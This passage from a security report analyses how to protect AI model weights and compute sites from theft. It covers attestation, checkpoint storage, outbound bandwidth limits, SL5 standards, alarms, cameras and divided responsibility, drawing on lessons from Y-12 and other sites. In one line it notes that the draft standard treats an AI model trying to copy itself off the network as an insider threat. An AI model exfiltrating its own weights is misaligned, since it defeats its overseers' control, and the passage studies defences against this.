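The site then has to protect the key, which it can do by releasing it only to chips that first prove what software they are running. When such a chip starts up, it measures its software and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware. A separate system checks the result against a list of approved software and releases the key only if it matches an entry.

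Engineers call this proof attestation. It is part of confidential computing, which aims to protect data while a machine is using it. A whitepaper by the AI company Anthropic describes how to design such a system for a service that runs trained models, to protect users' data, the models' weights or both. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly considered confidential computing an important next step, but it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

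Every copy of the weights needs this protection, including those kept only as a precaution. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so companies regularly save checkpoints, copies that let training resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and "a portable copy of the model." It finds that existing security standards do not cover checkpoints well enough and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

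A company that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days while training a model, and deleted none, would have 2,160 copies. Each of the last few hundred would probably be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. Keeping only the latest three would still allow training to resume after most faults. But if a saboteur had quietly corrupted the model a week earlier, all three would be corrupted too. A company that needs older checkpoints to recover from sabotage should therefore keep only a few, encrypted, in a separate place.

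### Limits on outgoing data

A site can also restrict how fast data leaves. A service that answers questions in text sends out very little data compared with the size of the model, so a low limit need not stop it from working. RAND gives the example of a server whose output hardware limits to 400 kilobytes an hour. (It converts this to about 100 bits a second, but it is about 100 bytes.) For the 500-gigabyte model:

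500 gigabytes ÷ 400 kilobytes an hour = 1.25 million hours, or about 143 years

RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than its file, because a rounded or partial copy might be enough for a thief. Even 50 gigabytes would take 14 years to transfer.

RAND also suggests a much looser quota for approved researchers of 1 gigabyte a month each, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 50 months to take out 50 gigabytes, but an intruder in control of all 50 accounts would need one month. The company would have to watch the total as well as each account.

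Smaller models are harder to protect by limiting output because they take less time to transfer. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take over three years to move at 5 kilobits a second. The trillion-parameter model in the example would take about 25 years at that speed. RAND warns that limits on output may stop being practical if small models become dangerous enough to be worth stealing.

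RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and disrupt little work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate users. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as models are large and the outputs are text. The case is weaker for researchers who study a model's internals, because they may need to extract far more data.

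### What these protections can't do against someone in the room

A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the chip an attractive target for physical attack, and that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to withstand. A buyer therefore has no assurance from the maker that these features will protect a machine from an intruder standing beside it.

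RAND likewise concluded that encryption alone does not stop an attacker who can reach the machine. Specialized security hardware is harder to break into. RAND thought that probably only large organizations would develop the skill to do it, but it believed capable states could.

Encryption keys are also small. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and would pass through RAND's 400-kilobyte limit in less than a second. An attacker needs both the key and the encrypted weights, so a site should avoid storing them together. If it suspects that a key has leaked, it should treat any encrypted copy outside its control as stolen.

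Research secrets pose the same problem. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said that a valuable discovery about how to train models can be just a couple of lines of code. Another RAND study notes that such insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Bandwidth limits can't stop an employee from leaking what they remember.

Limiting the data that can leave over a network does not stop someone from carrying a drive out the door. As these limits become more effective, thieves have more reason to enter the site and take the data in person.

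### What the SL5 draft asks for

RAND defined five security levels for AI companies. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND said no company could yet reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

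Much of the draft comes from American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Machines with access to the protected models must be in hardened rooms with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. The racks that hold the models need metal shielding that weakens escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because a skilled listener can extract information from them.

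At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the room, and they must escort everyone else. If 1 cleared employee in 100 were willing to help a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing only 1 time in 10,000. The advantage shrinks if employees choose their own partners, so companies should rotate the pairs. It also shrinks if each person relaxes because the other is watching, as Scott Sagan warned about guards at nuclear sites.

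The rules on alarm response times fit the copying times reasonably well. The government standard requires a response within 5 minutes if secret material is open in the room, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A running AI computer is closer to open material than to locked material. A 5-minute response would interrupt an 8-minute copy, but a 15-minute response would not.

The draft requires protected models to run on isolated networks, each within a single building, with hardware that limits how much data can leave. The limit would also slow down an AI model that tried to copy itself off the network, which the draft treats as a kind of insider threat. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft offers only a speculative alternative, having couriers carry updates between sites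 once a day.

The rule also brings portable media back into the building, and portable media were the problem at Los Alamos. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" without specifying them. At a minimum, a site should log each drive, have two people accompany it and send the key separately.

Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled, among other things, the bandwidth limits or how much shielding is necessary. They also ask whether a building's certification means much when it comes from the company's own security chief, as the draft allows. Y-12 is a reason for doubt, since its operator rated its own security as good until three activists reached the uranium store.

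Sites that only run finished models may be able to achieve some of this soon. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites with one-way data links, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

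### Whether a thief would bother with the fence

One could object that nobody would climb a fence to steal a file. A hacker can work from another country with little risk of arrest, and an employee already has a badge.

Stealing data usually doesn't require breaching a physical perimeter. RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, and only 7 of them involve unauthorized physical access. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, but their views on physical attacks varied widely. Of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12 percent involved some physical element. That figure covers many kinds of organizations and data, so it is only a rough guide to how someone would steal an AI model.

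Thieves can choose their route, and the easiest one changes as a company improves its security. Suppose a thief has a 30 percent chance of success through the network, 20 percent through an insider and 5 percent over the fence. A better fence achieves nothing, because the thief will use the network. If the company then cuts the network and insider chances to 2 and 3 percent, the fence becomes the best way in.

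In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were at about RAND's second security level and approaching the third, the first designed to withstand insiders. A company in that position should probably put any additional security money into its network and staff. A company aiming for the fifth level (SL5) has to disconnect its most valuable models from outside networks and can no longer treat the building's security as secondary.

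Some physical measures also work against insiders, because they too have to get the data out. The archivist at Los Alamos did not need to cross a fence, but she had to carry the drive and the papers out of the room. According to the notice of violation, as reported by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, the laboratory had no physical checks to stop material from leaving. A search at the door might have found the papers, though a flash drive would have been easier to miss. Locked racks and disabled ports would have been more reliable, because they would have prevented her from making the copy.

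## Which patterns apply to AI compute sites

No published inquiry appears to cover a physical break-in aimed at model weights. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that a spy could walk into a shared data center, but name no case of this happening. The lack of known cases may mean that nobody has tried or that someone succeeded unnoticed.

Without such an inquiry, the best available test is whether AI compute sites share the condition that produced each pattern elsewhere. This test provides weaker evidence than an inquiry would, because a site can meet every condition for a failure and never have one.

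### Who would have to tell the public

The public knows about the broken camera at Y-12 because an inspector general had a right to the records and published his findings. A private data center has no such inspector, and its operator may not have to publish a report.

The law could require operators to disclose some incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) mentions more than 50 state breach notification laws and federal requirements such as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the state laws mainly protect personal information, so a theft of model weights alone might not trigger them. The commission's rules cover only companies with public investors, and only incidents that matter to those investors.

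*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

Newer rules go a little further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a theft of weights to a state office, but only if it results in death or injury. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign its security chapter to report serious breaches, including stolen weights, to the EU's AI Office. Neither requires companies to publish details of the security failure, such as which camera was out and for how long.

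Government inquiries into computer breaches don't always reach the public either. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, submitted written testimony for the same U.S. House hearing as Visner (2026), held on April 29, 2026. He wrote that the Trump administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, while it was investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. As of the hearing, the public had not seen the board's findings.

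Inspectors also need a standard to measure a site against, and AI data centers do not yet have one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lays the groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to "a correlative initiative." In mid-November, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) still urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings. For now, data center owners largely decide for themselves how to secure their sites, according to Bloomberg Government.

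### Ignored alarms

Operators elsewhere learned to ignore alarms because nearly all of them were harmless and they did not have time to check each one. AI sites also have many harmless causes of alarms. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest data centers fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Shah and Feldman add that short-term local contractors often do routine server swaps. Sites still building new halls next to running ones also have construction crews, deliveries and temporary gates.

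Suppose a technician visits a rack once an hour to fix a fault, and 1 visit in 50 sets off an alarm because the work order was late or listed the wrong rack. That makes 8,760 visits and about 175 alarms a year. If a spy opens a rack once in ten years, the operator sees about 1,750 harmless alarms for each real one.

At 175 alarms a year, a guard gets only about one every two days and can check each of them, even though an operator who dismissed them all would nearly always be right. Checking every alarm is harder at the outer fence during construction. If 500 workers come through each day and 1 in 100 sets off an alarm, the crews alone cause five harmless alarms a day.

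Nuisance alarms are easier to clear at an AI site than at a substation at night, because a technician's work is recorded and a deer's movements are not. Software can compare each alarm with the badge records and the maintenance schedule and clear most of them without human review. This could remove much of the nuisance-alarm problem in a finished hall.

Automatic clearing works only if the schedule is accurate and the guards can see it. That was not the case at Y-12, where officers said crews turned up unannounced. Automatic clearing also hides a contractor who has a valid work order but intends harm. Guo and Tomlinson count contractors among the insiders who might steal or sabotage a model.

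No operator has published its alarm counts, so outsiders cannot tell how often guards at AI sites ignore alarms. But the condition behind this pattern is present, and it applies unchanged even though the target is data. The pattern applies most clearly at sites still under construction.

### Broken cameras and missing recordings

At Y-12 a guard could stand in for a broken camera, so more urgent work kept delaying the repair. An AI site always has work more urgent than fixing a camera. If a rack of 72 AI chips earns $3 per chip an hour, the operator loses about $5,200 for each day the rack is down. A broken camera in the corridor costs the operator nothing that day, so a manager with one free technician will send them to the rack.

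Engineers at these sites are also used to working around faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe software that bypasses failed hardware so a training run can continue. That is sensible when thousands of chips do the same job, but a door may have only one camera covering it.

Data center companies may be much better at maintenance than Y-12 was, because their business depends on keeping equipment running. Nobody has published figures on camera outages at AI sites that would show whether they are.

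The larger difference from Y-12 is that a broken camera can leave investigators without evidence of the breach. A cut fence leaves a visible hole, but after a data theft, a recording of someone at a rack may be the only proof that a copy left the building. A guard posted in place of the camera might stop an intruder, but investigators who learn of the theft ten months later would have no footage to review.

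Computer logs are usually a better record of copying than video, but investigators would want both. A log shows which account copied a file, but it may not show who was using the account if several people were in the room. Logs may also miss someone who tampered with the hardware without using an account.

A recording is useful only if it still exists when someone asks for it. Suppose a camera works 98 percent of the time and the site deletes recordings after 90 days. The company learns of a theft at some point in the following year, with every day equally likely. The chance that it still has the recording is:

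0.98 × 90 ÷ 365 = 0.24

Keeping recordings for a year would raise the chance of having the footage to 0.98, while a camera that never broke would raise it only to 0.25. A company that repairs every camera within a day but deletes footage after three months therefore still has the larger problem, which is short retention. Keeping video longer adds storage costs, and privacy law limits how long some sites may keep it.

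The pattern therefore applies to AI compute sites in a changed form. Their operators have to worry about gaps in the record as well as in the guards' view, and some of those gaps come from working cameras.

### Cost-cutting and divided responsibility

The NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security money, and the site cut patrols. AI companies do not seem to be under similar budget pressure. David Britt, an executive at Salute, which provides services to 80 percent of the world's data center operators, told Bloomberg Government that there had been "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security. Some sites have bought robot dogs. Britt sells security, so he isn't a neutral source, but there is no public evidence that operators were cutting guards in 2026.

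That part of the pattern does not apply for now, but it could later, since the NNSA's security budget also doubled before it was cut. Even without cuts, IAPS expects private companies to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a breach falls on the rest of society.

At Y-12 and Metcalf, responsibility was divided, and the people who saw a problem could not order the repair. Many data centers divide responsibility in the same way by design. In colocation, several companies rent space for their machines in one building. According to Shah and Feldman, over nine in ten of the world's public data centers work this way, but they provide only about a fifth of all computing capacity. The landlord typically controls the doors and hires the guards, while each tenant owns its racks and may rent the machines to a model developer.

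Suppose a sensor on a tenant's rack goes off at night. The tenant's staff, in another city, see the alarm but have no authority over the guard. The guard works for a company hired by the landlord and may not have permission to open the tenant's cage. Nobody tells the developer whose model is on the machine. A simpler version of this problem occurred at Metcalf, where the construction yard's alarms did not reach PG&E's control center.

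Y-12 had the NNSA and two contractors, so three pairs of organizations had to cooperate. An AI compute site with a landlord, a guard company, a tenant and a developer has six pairs. If each organization signs a contract only with the next in line, three of the six pairs have no contract.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centers, where users, model owners and operators each need protection from the others. Tenants may not know who their neighbors are, because landlords rarely tell them. A January 2025 US rule would have required companies to keep model weights off servers that hold other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead.

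A leading AI company can avoid most of this by occupying a whole building. Shah and Feldman's figures suggest that most computing capacity is outside colocation, and the most valuable models probably are too. An owner who also employs the guards can put everything under one manager.

The only occupant of a data center does not always own it. Microsoft will lease the large data center under construction in Amsterdam, according to *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026). IAPS also counts attacks where several vendors share responsibility for defense among the most urgent problems. The pattern of divided responsibility applies fully to colocation sites, and less strongly where one company runs the whole site.

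The cheapest remedy is a clause in every contract naming one person on duty who can send a guard to any rack. Tenants with valuable models should also insist on knowing who rents the space next to them.

### Mistaking one kind of intruder for another

People at other sites took intruders for maintenance crews, scrap thieves or colleagues, because those were the people who usually turned up. The usual intruders at data centers are protesters and metal thieves.

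On November 6, 2026, protesters broke into the building site of Microsoft's planned data center in Amsterdam, climbed a crane and set off flares. Police detained 150 to 200 people (Corder and Naishadham, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, 2026). The protesters climbed the fences even though police were already there (eNCA, *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that police had seized break-in tools from protesters beforehand, and that some of those arrested had items allegedly stolen from the site.

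Thieves have mostly wanted things they can sell. In August, police in Loudoun County, Virginia, arrested three men with about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data center building site (Oladimeji, *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*, 2026). Others have targeted AI hardware in transit, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026).

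Guards at AI sites probably don't think intruders are harmless, given recent violence and threats. *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (Miami Herald, 2026) describes 13 shots fired into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data center, and a firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Montgomery's testimony, one strike cut off transportation, food delivery and financial services for millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

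After a year like that, complacency like that at Manda Bay seems unlikely. The more likely mistake is to expect the wrong kind of harm. A guard worried about sabotage will look for damage and relax after finding only paint or a missing reel of copper. Police may make the same mistake. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers (*Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*). This might warn them of a protest, but not of a spy, who has no reason to post anything.

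The break-ins in Amsterdam and Virginia were at building sites, which presumably held no model weights, so they are poor evidence about theft. They are still relevant because, as IAPS warns, an attacker can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. Building sites may also become more attractive targets as finished halls get better protection. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has seen a similar shift in anti-AI violence, from executives with security details to "softer, more accessible targets."

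After a break-in, a site should therefore work out which areas the intruders could have reached and inspect the equipment there before using it. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and finds tampering half the time, and a stolen model would cost the company $200 million. The inspection is worthwhile if the chance that an intruder tampered with something, in a way that would lead to a theft, is above:

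50,000 ÷ (0.5 × 200,000,000) = 1 in 2,000

Nobody knows how likely it is that an intruder has a hidden purpose. It is probably less likely for a crowd that arrives with flares and banners than for one person who was caught on camera near the cable trenches and took nothing. The pattern applies in a changed form, because guards can take an intruder seriously and still close the case too early once they find an ordinary motive.

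### Slow escalation between the guards and the computers

At the White House, the officer who could have locked the door got no warning over the radio. At an AI site, the most useful lock may be digital, on the storage that holds the checkpoints or on the system that releases encryption keys. Staff could activate it within seconds, but only if they knew an intruder had come through a door.

AI companies have not said publicly whether a physical alarm triggers any such step. The NIST draft places monitoring of the computing environment in a security operations center and leaves the perimeter to the other initiative. The link between alarm and response could get lost because the guards' message to the computer staff falls partly under each.

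In the earlier example, a thief needed about 8 minutes to copy a 500-gigabyte model, and guards who took 15 minutes arrived too late. If the door alarm locked the storage after 30 seconds, the thief would have copied about 30 gigabytes, or 6 percent of the model.

A lock can't take back weights that a running chip has already decrypted, and revoking a key has no effect on a machine that has already used it. An employee with permission to be in the room would not set off the alarm.

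Operators will worry more about the cost. At $3 per chip per hour, a training run on 100,000 chips costs $300,000 an hour, so stopping it for ten minutes costs $50,000. Few managers would accept that cost because a technician was at the wrong rack.

But the lock need not stop the run. Training regularly writes checkpoints and normally reads one only to recover from a fault, so the site could block reading alone. If faults come once an hour on average, one will fall within a ten-minute lock about 15 percent of the time, and the run will then wait about 5 minutes:

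0.15 × 5 = 0.75 minutes, or about $3,750

Guo and Tomlinson describe ways to recover from some faults without returning to a checkpoint, which would reduce the cost further. Even so, the 175 rack alarms in the earlier example would cost about $650,000 a year, which is a good reason to make sure the work orders are correct.

The lock should also work without anyone's approval. The NIST draft recommends final human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into service, which makes sense for a step that is hard to undo. But requiring approval for a ten-minute lock would recreate the chain of relayed messages that failed at the White House.

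How a site would escalate an incident to outside authorities is also unsettled. The April hearing was meant to find out whether the Department of Homeland Security has the authority and resources to defend such systems, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026). CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that the chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that current policy does not clearly establish which federal agency would lead the response to an attack on a data center. Britain has already made data centers a critical infrastructure sector of their own.

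The FBI has increased its contacts with data center operators (Bloomberg Government), but the first officers to arrive at a breach will usually be local. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs should take part in the planning, with help from the industry.

In the Virginia copper theft, officers responded to a reported burglary shortly before 12:30 a.m. on July 31, and police found the wire in a rental truck the next day. That was fast enough to recover copper but would be too slow to protect data. The pattern still applies to AI compute sites, but there the computer staff have to act before the police do.

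### The verdicts

Cost-cutting and divided responsibility have separate rows because the evidence on them points in different directions.

| Pattern | Condition that produced it elsewhere | Do AI compute sites share it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored alarms | Nearly all alarms were harmless, and operators lacked time to check | Yes, because of construction and constant hardware repairs, though work orders can explain many alarms | Applies as it stands |
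| Unrepaired equipment | A substitute made the fault seem tolerable | Probably, and a substitute guard leaves no recording | Applies in changed form |
| Contractor cost-cutting | The client cut the security budget | No sign of it in 2026 | Does not apply for now |
| Divided responsibility | Those who saw a fault could not order the repair | Yes in colocation, less so where one company runs the site | Applies as it stands |
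| Assuming an intruder is harmless | Earlier intruders had been harmless or seemed so | Partly, since guards fear violence but may overlook a spy | Applies in changed form |
| Slow escalation | Warnings reached the people who could act too late | Unknown, but guards and computer staff may have no direct link | Applies in changed form |
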